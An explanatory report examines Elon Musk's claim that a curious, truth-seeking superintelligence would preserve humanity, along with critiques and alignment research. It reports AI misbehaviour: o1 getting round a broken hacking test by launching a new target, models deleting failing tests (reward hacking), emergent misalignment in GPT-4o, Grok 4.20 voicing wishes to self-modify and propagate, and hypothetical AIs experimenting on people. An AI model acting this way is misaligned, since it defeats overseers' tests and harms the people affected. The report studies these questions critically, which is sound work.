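# Elon Musk's claim that a curious, truth-seeking AI would keep humanity safe, and how it has held up

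## What did Musk claim, and why did he think curiosity would make AI safe?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has argued since 2023 that the safest artificial intelligence would be one whose main goal is to understand the universe. He thinks such an AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting. This claim, which this report calls the curiosity thesis, was the founding idea of xAI, the company Musk launched in July 2023 that makes the chatbot Grok.

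Musk's claim is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. He proposes curiosity as an answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to have, and act on, the goals its makers intend. Grok is not a superintelligence, so although its behaviour today is some evidence about whether xAI knows how to build a truth-seeking AI, it is rather weak evidence about what a vastly smarter AI would do with humanity.

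### From TruthGPT to xAI

Musk already had a grievance against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when he came to the idea. He had helped found it in 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. He said in a 2023 talk (transcript on Readwise) that he had grown alarmed at Google's co-founder Larry Page, who did not seem to take AI safety seriously and once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humanity. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and OpenAI later became a profit-seeking company allied with Microsoft. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he also began to complain about its politics. "What we need is TruthGPT," he tweeted on 17 February 2023, as quoted in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. The Associated Press story *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (Fortune, 2023) reports that he registered a company in Nevada, X.AI Corp, about three weeks later.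 That March he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

Musk made the safety claim on 17 April, when Fox News broadcast the first part of his interview with its host Tucker Carlson. He accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" (quoted in Gizmodo Australia). By lying he meant political correctness, which he treated as a polite name for untruth, and he told Carlson that teaching an AI to deceive was one path to dystopia (TheWrap, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival*). He therefore planned to build his own "maximum truth-seeking AI". He said this "might be the best path to safety", because an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). He compared humanity's position to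 that of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but do not (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out "what the hell*, 2023).

xAI launched on 12 July 2023. Its mission, as Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon,’*, reported, was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk explained himself that evening on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service, alongside two members of Congress. He would pause work on superintelligence if he could, he said in remarks that appear in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, but he did not think a pause was realistic, and so he wanted to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later he held a second Spaces talk with the xAI team. Someone was going to build the thing, he argued there, and a spectator has little influence over how it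 turns out.

### Schmidhuber got there first, with a catch

The idea has a precedent. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist best known for a type of neural network that phone makers used for speech recognition, has long worked on "artificial curiosity", or programs that look for things they can learn from. In a December 2017 interview in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that smarter-than-human AIs would be "super interested" in people and in their own origins.

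But Schmidhuber expected the interest to last only until the AIs understood life and civilisation, after which they would care mostly about one another. He repeated this a year later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, comparing the AIs to people who lose interest in things once they understand them. This follows from his view of curiosity, in which a learner has nothing to gain from a subject it has exhausted.

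In Schmidhuber's version, people would be safe mostly because the AIs would leave Earth for space, where there is vastly more sunlight. He pointed out that humans are much smarter than frogs and there are still plenty of frogs, though he granted that humans have wiped out many species by accident. The stronger claim, that superintelligent AI scientists would feel motivated to protect life, appears in VoiceRank's summary of a later interview, again alongside the prediction that they would find other AIs more interesting.

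Musk may have heard some of this from Schmidhuber himself. According to Teslarati, Schmidhuber told an interviewer years before xAI existed that he had talked to Musk "for hours" to allay his fears about AI. That doesn't prove Musk took the idea from him, and Musk's version omits Schmidhuber's claim that the AIs would get bored.

### The argument, premise by premise

Musk has never set the argument out formally, but his statements fit together like this:

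1. Superintelligence is coming, and people will not be able to control it.
2. Its makers can nevertheless give it the goal of understanding the universe.
3. To a mind with that goal, humanity is worth more alive than gone.

If all three hold, a superintelligence with that goal would preserve humanity.

The first premise explains the urgency. In July 2023 Musk expected a machine "smarter than any human at anything" within five or six years. If people can't correct such a machine after switching it on, they can't fix a badly chosen goal, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the goal it starts with.

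The second premise is about engineering, and Musk has said least about it. Developers cannot write a purpose directly into an AI. They shape a model largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and penalising others so that it produces more of the rewarded kind. They can also give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company places ahead of each user's message. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander objected that a developer who rewards curious-looking behaviour cannot be sure which of many possible goals the model has learned.

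Musk usually supports the third premise by comparing Mars with Earth. He told the second Spaces audience that he loves Mars, but that it is much less interesting than Earth with humans on it. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quoted a version in which he said that all the planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably not as interesting as humanity.

He explained his reasoning more fully in February 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, to its host John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk argued that an AI has to be curious, and has to exist, to understand the universe. He thinks understanding also requires intelligence and consciousness, so the AI should want more of both, and more kinds of both, including humanity. A curious AI would also want to find out where humanity goes next. When Patel asked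 why the AI would not prefer whatever it could turn people into, Musk answered that wiping people out would free up only enough material for a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, all much alike, and the AI would lose all the information that humanity carries.

The argument about what the AI would gain by removing people is better than the one about Mars, because it can hold even if people are not the most interesting thing in the universe, as long as they are worth more to the AI than that gain. Patel conceded that, on this view, the AI might keep humans on Earth alongside a million varieties of robot. But an AI that kept humans because they were interesting might not keep them safe and well.

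### Why not just teach it to be good?

The obvious alternative is to give the AI good values directly. Musk had two arguments against how he thought his competitors were doing this.

One of Musk's reasons was that anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. Worse, he said, the result can flip into its opposite. CMSWire's report of the second Spaces talk quotes him as saying, "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time." Luigi is a Nintendo hero and Waluigi his villainous opposite, and AI researchers had already borrowed the names for a theory about chatbots. Alexander's explanation is roughly that training a model towards a goal teaches it a direction, which a small disturbance could then reverse, though he doubts that this happens much. Musk believed that truth was immune because physics has no opposite for a model to flip to.

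Musk's other argument is that nobody should force an AI to lie. He bases it on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills members of its crew. On Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith without letting them know about it, and it worked out that it could obey by delivering them dead. In 2023 he drew a different lesson from the same plot, that nobody should give an AI impossible objectives, which has no special connection with truth.

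### Four things that "truth-seeking" can mean

Musk uses this one word for several ideas. In the second Spaces talk alone, he said he wanted an AI that was maximally curious, kept the gap between its beliefs and reality as small as possible, said what it really believed, and was not politically correct. These are roughly curiosity, accuracy, honesty and political neutrality, and an AI can have any of them without the rest.

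Suppose someone asks whether last year's minimum wage increase eliminated jobs in their city, and good payroll records show that it eliminated a few hundred.

- A *curious* AI wants to find out. It goes through the records and compares the city with its neighbours. Nothing about curiosity makes it tell the user what it found.
- An *accurate* AI answers "a few hundred", whether or not it has any interest in the matter.
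- An *honest* AI that has read only a bad study believes the rise cost no jobs, and says so. It is wrong, but it has not lied.
- A *politically neutral* AI might give the employers' case and the unions' case equal room and never mention the number.

Musk's phrase "not politically correct" does not quite describe the last of these either, since an answer can offend the left and still favour the right. On questions that are truly matters of opinion, he came closer to neutrality by proposing that the AI say which answer follows from which starting beliefs.

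The curiosity thesis depends on the first meaning. The HAL argument is about the third, and the complaint against OpenAI mixes the third with the fourth. To connect the first two, Musk told Patel and Collison that a deluded mind only thinks it understands the universe, and that an engineer who gets the physics wrong builds a rocket that explodes. That is a fair reason to expect a curious AI to want accurate beliefs, but not to expect it to tell people the truth. Patel pointed out in the interview that an AI could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to people. Musk answered that it would at least have to know what is physically real.

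Patel also brought up the scientists who did excellent physics under Stalin and Hitler. Musk replied that people work within a system they can't escape. As an example, he said the Nazis nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun for preferring the moon to weapons. "But then he helped them, right?" said Patel. The example does not seem to help Musk, because von Braun's rigour about rockets did not determine whom he built them for.

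### What had changed by 2026

Musk still held the thesis in the Cheeky Pint interview, but he was franker about its limits. He said that if there is a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be foolish to assume that people could control it, and all they can do is try to give it the right values. When Patel suggested that this made him a doomer who hoped the AI would keep people around because they were interesting, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic. He would not promise that Grok would stick to its mission, saying "These things are only probabilities", but he thought trying was better than not trying. He had also hedged in 2023, so this is partly a change of emphasis.

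Musk's view of what to preserve had also shifted, or at least he now stated it more plainly. He put intelligence and consciousness first and treated humanity's expansion as a "corollary", with people "along for the ride". But he also planned to remind Grok who its "daddy" was and to tell it not to forget human consciousness. That reminder would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough to protect people, and it looks like a mild form of the programmed morality he had warned against three years earlier.

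xAI itself has since become part of SpaceX. In 2023 Musk had counted it an advantage that xAI was not publicly traded, because it could then give true but unpopular answers without pressure from the stock market. By February 2026 Collison was asking him about a public offering of SpaceX shares, a subject on which Musk said he had to be careful.

xAI's official language has moved further from the curiosity argument than Musk's own. In a risk-management framework dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gives its mission as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", with no mention of curiosity. The company plans to keep control of its models through oversight, tests in sealed-off environments, and training against deception and sycophancy (telling users, or an owner, what they want to hear). These methods are common at AI companies, and none depends on the AI finding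 people interesting. xAI also calls the exact scenarios in which humans lose control "speculative", although Musk had said four months earlier that he did not expect humans to stay in control.

In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says he told them that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore thought this made no sense, because if nobody can control AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. The curiosity thesis would answer this objection, since whoever builds AI first might get to choose its goals. But that answer depends on the second and third premises, and Musk gave only the first in the reported remarks.

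## Would an AI that wanted to understand the universe keep people alive and well?

Suppose xAI builds a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to understand the universe. (Whether anyone can give an AI that goal is a separate problem.) Musk's third premise is that it would find humanity more valuable alive than gone. Even if he is right, it might keep people alive without leaving them free or happy, and much of the criticism is about that possibility.

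### Fruit flies, rats and lizard-people

Biologists have found fruit flies fascinating for more than a century, but their interest has harmed the flies. Scott Alexander opened his July 2023 case against Musk's goal with this example. He argued that an AI that finds people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer to compare them, or keep everyone in tanks and prod them.

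The analogy is a bit unfair to scientists, many of whom study animals without interfering. A primatologist who wants to know how wild gorillas behave won't learn much by caging them. But she leaves them alone because her question requires it. Someone who wants to know how a gorilla's kidneys work needs kidneys to examine, and a superintelligence trying to understand everything would presumably want to know about both behaviour and kidneys.

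Like Schmidhuber, Alexander expected the AI's interest in humans to fade. He noted that researchers have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Unlike a rat colony, humanity keeps coming up with new things, so the AI might never finish studying it. But to hold the AI's attention, people would have to stay more interesting than anything it could study in their place. Alexander's example was a race of sentient lizard-people, which might appeal to the AI after a thousand years of watching humans do well.

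Keeping people alive also may not be the most efficient way to learn about them. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and rely on simulations from then on. The simulated people could be crude, like the residents in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. The AI also might not share human ideas about what is interesting. Alexander suggested that if the most complex thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, it might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. He predicted that it would scan everybody, destroy the originals, run its simulations, lose interest, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

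Alexander was partly joking (a "Superintelligent AI Congress" cancels the accelerator halfway through), and nobody knows what a superintelligence would find worth studying. But his objection doesn't depend on any particular one of these stories being true, because Musk's claim holds only if the AI would prefer a free and thriving humanity to all of them and to every other option it might think of.

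Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its warnings about superintelligence. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. Alexander mostly treats people as something for the AI to study, while Yudkowsky and Soares also see them as in the way, since the land and power that keep a city going could be used for computers and telescopes. Yudkowsky may have replied directly to Musk's argument on Twitter in 2023, but such a reply is hard to find. The two had already exchanged messages about AI there that February.

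### An invented example

Imagine that the AI could put a number on how much it would learn from each thing it might do with the Earth. These numbers are made up:

- Strip the planet to bare rock: 1 unit of knowledge.
- Leave humanity alone and watch: 100 units.
- Experiment on people, or scan them and run simulations: 10,000 units.

Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars sets the option scoring 100 against the option scoring 1, and humanity wins easily. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". But "not humanity" includes everything else the AI could do with the same atoms. A maximiser, meaning an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option, would choose the one scoring 10,000. Musk has asked for a "maximally curious" AI, so it seems fair to treat it as a maximiser. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise complains,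 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that in the latest version of the argument Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives.

The result depends only on how the numbers rank. If meddling with people spoiled the data so badly that the AI learned just 50 units from it, a maximiser would leave them alone too. The example also assumes the AI can choose only one option, but a superintelligence able to use the whole solar system could simulate people elsewhere and leave the Earth as it was. Musk's better argument starts from that possibility.

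### More kinds of mind, as well as more minds

In the Cheeky Pint interview, Musk argued that an AI that wiped people out would gain only a few more near-identical robots and lose everything it could learn from humanity. He accepted that robots would do most of the work of colonising the galaxy, but he thought the AI should want "scope" as well as "scale".

Mowshowitz asks why the robots have to be identical. If the AI values variety, it can build varied robots. People would then have to be more interesting than any new mind the same materials could support, which is much harder than being more interesting than another copy of the same robot.

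This weakens Musk's reply but does not fully refute it. However varied the robots were, none of them would be the species that evolved on this planet and built the AI, and if the AI destroyed that species, it could not recover the future the species would have had. A curious AI that isn't sure what it will want to know in a million years therefore has a reason to preserve humanity. The more resources that takes, the stronger the reason has to be.

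### Half a billionth of the sunlight

The cost could be tiny. Musk told Patel and Collison that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, and he was right. Earth blocks sunlight like a disc of radius *r* = 6,400 km, at a distance *d* = 150 million km from the Sun. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius, so Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

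πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave Earth even the tiny fraction of the sun's light that reaches it. He compared it to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. Selling him a cookie for $77 would be no easier, because he would have to want the cookie, value it at more than $77, and have no cheaper way to get one.

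Yudkowsky was arguing against the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big, even if nobody has made them care about people, and not against Musk. He made an exception for an AI with "some fondness" for something on Earth that needs sunlight. A curious AI might qualify, or at least it has some reason to let Earth keep its sunlight, unlike an indifferent one.

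In the invented example, suppose the AI gains its 10,000 units by using the Sun's entire output on simulations, and that what it learns is proportional to the energy it uses. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would then lose it 10,000 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about five millionths of a unit. If real people could teach it even slightly more than that, beyond what the simulations had shown, it would learn more by sparing them. This is a decent answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. Free humans would be an inefficient use of that sunlight only if the AI learned less from them than from the last half-billionth of its computing power, and it isn't obvious that it would.

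But sparing people requires an AI to give up so little only if it already controls the Sun's energy. An AI still on Earth would have to build its first mines and power stations on the planet where people live, so leaving them alone would mean giving up a large share of the resources it can reach. It could move its industry into space first and never return for Earth's resources, but it would lose something through the delay too.

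The condition that the AI has no easier way to satisfy its curiosity is harder for Musk to meet, because Alexander's scans and simulations might provide one. A scan would record people only as they were on one day, whereas Musk wants the AI to see what they do next. Simulations could show many versions of what they might do next, but probably not what these particular people would really have done, since small errors would grow. "Understand the universe" could mean learning the general laws of intelligent life, for which simulations might well be enough, or learning the actual history of this planet, for which the AI would need the planet itself.

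Yudkowsky also thinks it unlikely that an AI would be only moderately curious and leave the last of the sunlight unused, because companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and that teaches them persistence. In a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's own setup, launched a fresh copy of the target and had it print the secret file. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy. The hacking test is one anecdote, but his point about incentives seems right, and Musk wants his AI to discover new physics, which calls for persistence.

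### What would the AI be paying for?

The sunlight calculation shows at most that a curious AI might keep people in existence. Experimenting on living people takes roughly the same sunlight as watching them, and in the example the AI learns far more from experimenting.

An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but there would still be more than enough sunlight. His point was that an AI that wanted people alive could spare the energy even in a small solar system. But it follows that an AI that wanted only the information in people could house and feed them with a tiny fraction of the resources needed to preserve the Earth, without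 the oceans or the open sky.

Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy living in a world that an AI had arranged to be as interesting to itself as possible. He also separates two goals in Musk's slogan: having humans understand the universe, which requires humans, and having any mind understand it, which does not. Under the second goal, "nowhere" is the easiest answer to Musk's question of where humanity will go.

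That last objection depends on what counts as understanding. An AI that wanted as few unanswered questions as possible might prefer a simple, dead universe, while one that wanted a steady supply of new things to learn would prefer a complicated one. Musk's talk of what is "interesting" suggests that he has the second kind of AI in mind. He could avoid the objection by telling the AI to help humans understand the universe, but then he would be explicitly including people in the goal. The appeal of the curiosity thesis was that the AI would value them without being told to.

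On Cheeky Pint, Patel compared AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees. Humans are trying to understand the universe, he said, but they aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Musk, who had used chimpanzees as a reassuring example in 2023, answered that people have set up protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk thought an AI with the right values would do better and would want human civilisation to expand. He suggested that a good future would look most like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort among machines far smarter than they are. But the machines in those books are mostly fond of people, which goes beyond curiosity. Mowshowitz finds even the Culture fairly dystopian, because almost nobody's life in it makes any difference.

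Musk's chimpanzee example supports his claim less than he thinks. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for reasons that have little to do with chimpanzees. Curiosity also led researchers to spend decades infecting laboratory chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV. By 2015, when the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting that kind of research, scientists had other methods and many people thought it was wrong, but people were no more curious about chimpanzees than before.

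The argument about physicists under Hitler and Stalin is similar. Patel called Werner Heisenberg, who worked on Germany's wartime nuclear programme, an enthusiastic Nazi. That is at least an overstatement, since Heisenberg never joined the party. Musk's own example, Wernher von Braun, is better. Concentration-camp prisoners built von Braun's V-2 rockets in underground tunnels, and thousands of them died. This could happen without von Braun hating the prisoners, as long as he cared more about the rockets than about their lives. Mowshowitz reads Musk as conceding that scientists in such a system care about making the rockets fly and let others choose the targets. An AI that valued only understanding would be just as indifferent to the consequences of its work, and it would have nobody above it deciding how that work was used.

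### Obedience first, or no goals at all

Alexander called understanding the universe an admirable aim for an AI, but he objected to making it the whole safety plan. He proposed building an AI that follows orders and then, if Musk still liked the idea, ordering it to be curious. "If it starts vivisecting people, he can say 'Stop!' and it will," Alexander wrote. An AI that was curious from the start would have no reason to listen. Alexander credited Musk with not wanting to be a dictator, but pointed out that Musk would be choosing the AI's goal either way and could change his mind later only if the AI was obedient. He added that a curious AI might prefer to study insects, while an obedient one a little smarter than people could help make the next AI safe.

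Musk would presumably answer that nobody can give orders for long to something vastly smarter than they are. If so, obedience would be temporary, but still very valuable, because people could correct their mistakes while it lasted. However, an obedient superintelligence is only as safe as whoever gives the orders. Alexander hoped that power would stay spread among many people with many AIs.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposes building an AI that would understand the world without having goals to pursue in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes this "Scientist AI" as having two parts. One is a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data and estimates how likely each one is. The other answers questions by weighting all of those theories by their likelihood, so its answers are uncertain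 when good theories disagree. Because neither part is given goals, the AI could estimate how human societies change but would have no motive to experiment on a society to improve that estimate.

A system like that has no use for anyone's sunlight, and if it worked as intended, the fruit-fly objection would not apply to it. But a user could more or less turn it back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Bengio's group also suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and allows the action only if the risk is low enough. This would help only with agents whose makers agreed to install it, and Musk's case for building his own AI began with the belief that someone would build a superintelligence whatever he did.

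## Can a developer make an AI want the truth, and has xAI done so?

Musk's second premise is that the makers of a superintelligence can give it the goal of understanding the universe. Nobody can try this yet, but researchers know a fair amount about how training shapes the goals of smaller systems, and xAI has published test results for Grok since August 2025.

### Guatemala, Neptune and an empty solar system

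Reinforcement learning scores only what a model does. If two goals would produce the same behaviour in every training situation, they receive the same reward, so the developer cannot tell from the scores which goal the model has learned.

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines Musk rewarding every action that looks curious and punishing every action that doesn't. Eventually the AI is finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's icy moons, and it passes every test of curiosity. Its actual goal could still be any of these:

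- It wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with extra weight on whatever people find interesting. Once it is powerful enough it might destroy the solar system, because it can be sure of knowing everything about an empty one.
- It is curious about things that exist, but not about things that don't exist yet. It might stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters.
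- It looks for complexity, as information theory defines it. People are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people, so it might replace people with noise.

Alexander admits that he is exaggerating. But each of these AIs differs from the one Musk wants only in situations that never came up in training, such as having the power to take apart a solar system. A developer could add training cases about future children to address the second possibility, but only after thinking of it.

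Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human eating. Our ancestors' tastes led them to fairly healthy meals on the savannah, and the same tastes now lead people to Oreos. "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI," they write, and they count Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 as an early example. They accept that xAI can train Grok to be less evasive than its rivals, but deny that this settles what a much smarter successor would pursue.

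Musk could reply that an AI's desires don't need to be exact, and that a roughly curious AI would do. This might be a good reply for some goals, since a roughly helpful AI is still some help. Alexander suspects it is a bad one for curiosity, because getting curiosity slightly wrong is unusually dangerous and might produce an AI whose curiosity about people makes it want to cut them open.

### The agent and the television

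Researchers ran into a small version of this problem in 2018. Yuri Burda and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to play video games with no reward except for curiosity, which they had to define with a formula. At each step the agent predicted what it would see next, and its reward was the size of its mistake:

reward = (what it saw − what it predicted)²

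Under this formula, an agent gets almost no reward for walking down a corridor it has walked down a hundred times and a large reward for entering a new room, so it explores. Agents trained this way made progress through Super Mario Bros. without any reward for winning.

Then the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The agent could not learn to predict these pictures, however long it watched. If the screen showed only 0 or 1, with equal chances, the best prediction would be 0.5, which would earn a reward of 0.25 on every change of channel, forever. Agents in the maze with the television took much longer to learn the way to the goal. The formula was supposed to capture curiosity, but it kept rewarding the agent for watching static, much as in Alexander's third example.

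Decades earlier, Schmidhuber had proposed a fix: reward the agent for getting better at predicting, instead of for being wrong. The agent then gets no reward from static, because it never gets better at predicting it. But this is the kind of curiosity that led Schmidhuber to expect AIs to lose interest in people. Chatbot makers don't generally train with either formula, so we can't infer much about Grok from this, though it does suggest that "maximally curious" is much harder to specify than it sounds.

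### Finding things out without caring about them

Musk told Patel and Collison that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it doesn't have to be. An AI can investigate things because the answers are useful, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information.

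To adapt one of their examples with invented numbers, suppose an AI wants only titanium cubes and must choose between two mines. Mine A will certainly yield 100 cubes. Mine B is equally likely to yield 300 or none, which averages 150. Without more information, the AI should dig at B. If it surveys B first, half the time it finds ore and makes 300 cubes, and half the time it goes to A and makes 100. That averages 200, so the survey is worth up to 50 cubes.

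The AI will therefore survey the mine, and will look curious to anyone watching. It can even learn to investigate odd things for no clear reason, if experience shows that this sometimes helps it make more cubes. But it will stop studying the mine, or humanity, once it expects further study to leave it with fewer cubes. Rewarding an AI for investigating could produce this kind of mind as easily as the kind Musk wants.

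Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is more likely to calculate when learning is useful than to have a real drive towards curiosity, and that an AI with such a drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. The second claim seems weaker, because they also argue that a cube-maximiser would refuse a pill that made it want happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that truly valued learning would refuse to stop valuing it. They answer that an AI can have a drive without endorsing it, and that it would protect its curiosity only if it endorsed it. They also concede that language models may end up with some useful habits mixed into their basic values, as humans did, so Musk could get lucky.

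### Can physics keep an AI honest?

Patel raised a version of the training problem with Musk in February 2026. Developers reward a model when its solution to a problem passes a check, but the model can learn to pass without solving the problem, for instance by deleting the test that its code was failing. This is called reward hacking. Patel said that people can often catch it now, but may not when the AI is designing rocket engines in ways nobody understands.

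Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier" and that physics is "the one thing you can't fool". He said that in future, developers will train an AI by building what it designs and seeing whether it works, or by running experiments to check the physics it proposes.

An engine firing on a test stand is much harder to fake than a written exam, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that an AI can get the physics right and still lie to people. The engine could run even if the AI gave a false explanation of it or didn't disclose all its features. Musk answered that people already fool one another all the time with propaganda, which is true but doesn't support his claim. And nobody can safely run a physical test of whether a superintelligence would spare humanity, because a failed test would leave nobody to correct it.

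Musk gave a better answer when Patel asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking. He wants "debuggers" that trace a model's mistake or attempted deception to individual neurons if necessary, and then to the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this. In principle, such a tool could tell real curiosity apart from Alexander's imitations, which no test of behaviour can do reliably. Musk compared it to stepping through a C++ program to find the line where someone typed one equals sign instead of two. But the person who wrote that line knew what it was supposed to do, and nobody wrote the contents of a neural network. If developers retrain the model whenever the debugger finds a problem, they may also teach it to deceive in ways the debugger misses. Patel asked what Musk was waiting for before expanding this research a hundredfold. Musk said that xAI had several hundred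 engineers, but didn't say how many of them worked on it. The model cards xAI had published by August 2026, which report each model's abilities and safety tests, contain no results from such a tool.

### Luigi and HAL, after 2025

Musk argued against programming morality into an AI because good values can flip into their opposite (Waluigi) and because forcing an AI to lie can make it dangerous (HAL). In 2023 Alexander saw little evidence of flipping. He noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and that as a result it refused to praise Hitler, even after Alexander had got it to praise a series of other historical figures.

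Newer research makes the worry look more reasonable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Although the training had nothing to do with ethics or politics, the model then gave disturbing answers to a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. OpenAI researchers later got a similar effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They found that the extra training had strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model associated with villainous characters.

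That is a bit like the Waluigi effect, but the cause here was training on bad examples. The model presumably knew what villains are like from the human writing it had read, whether or not anybody had taught it to be good, so leaving morality out of the training would not remove that knowledge. A goal of truth could flip too, since truth-telling has an obvious opposite, and the model trained on wrong advice had moved towards it. Alexander made a similar point in 2023, writing that if values really flip, a maximally curious AI could become a maximally incurious one that sterilises the Earth because it prefers moon dust.

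The wrong-advice result gives the HAL argument more support. Musk told Patel that programming an AI to lie could make it "go insane and do terrible things", and training a model to give false answers did make it behave worse in general. However, when Betley's group trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security class, the model didn't behave worse in general. Whether the behaviour looks malicious seems to matter more than whether the output is faulty. Training a chatbot to be tactful about a sensitive subject is very different from training it to give patients harmful advice, and these experiments don't show that it has the same effect.

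### What xAI rewards

Alexander had wondered how a maximally curious AI would help anyone with office work. xAI seems to have dealt with this by training its models for such work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 mainly as a tool for coding and other professional tasks, though Musk also called it "maximally truth-seeking". xAI's model cards describe ordinary training methods: imitation of good examples, followed by reinforcement learning on human ratings, checkable answers and scores from other models. They don't mention rewarding curiosity or testing for it.

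The nearest thing to evidence of what Grok wants is in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Testers asked the model what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, and it expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and "explore the universe". The last fits the curiosity Musk hopes for, but self-propagation is closer to what people worry about. A model can produce such answers by drawing on science fiction or articles about xAI, so they are weak evidence.

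xAI does measure honesty, mostly with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that researchers released in 2025. The testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, it might play a publicist answering a customer's question about a faulty product. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

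MASK therefore doesn't measure accuracy or curiosity. A model would pass if it wrongly believed the minimum wage rise had eliminated no jobs and said so despite pressure to say otherwise. A model that dodged the question would also pass.

xAI has changed its methods several times. For Grok 4, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the main safeguard against lying was a line in the system prompt telling the model not to. This can work, but it is obedience more than a love of truth. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported that adding an instruction to be truthful cut dishonesty from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering. The same card states in one place that the released model has such an instruction and in another that it doesn't.

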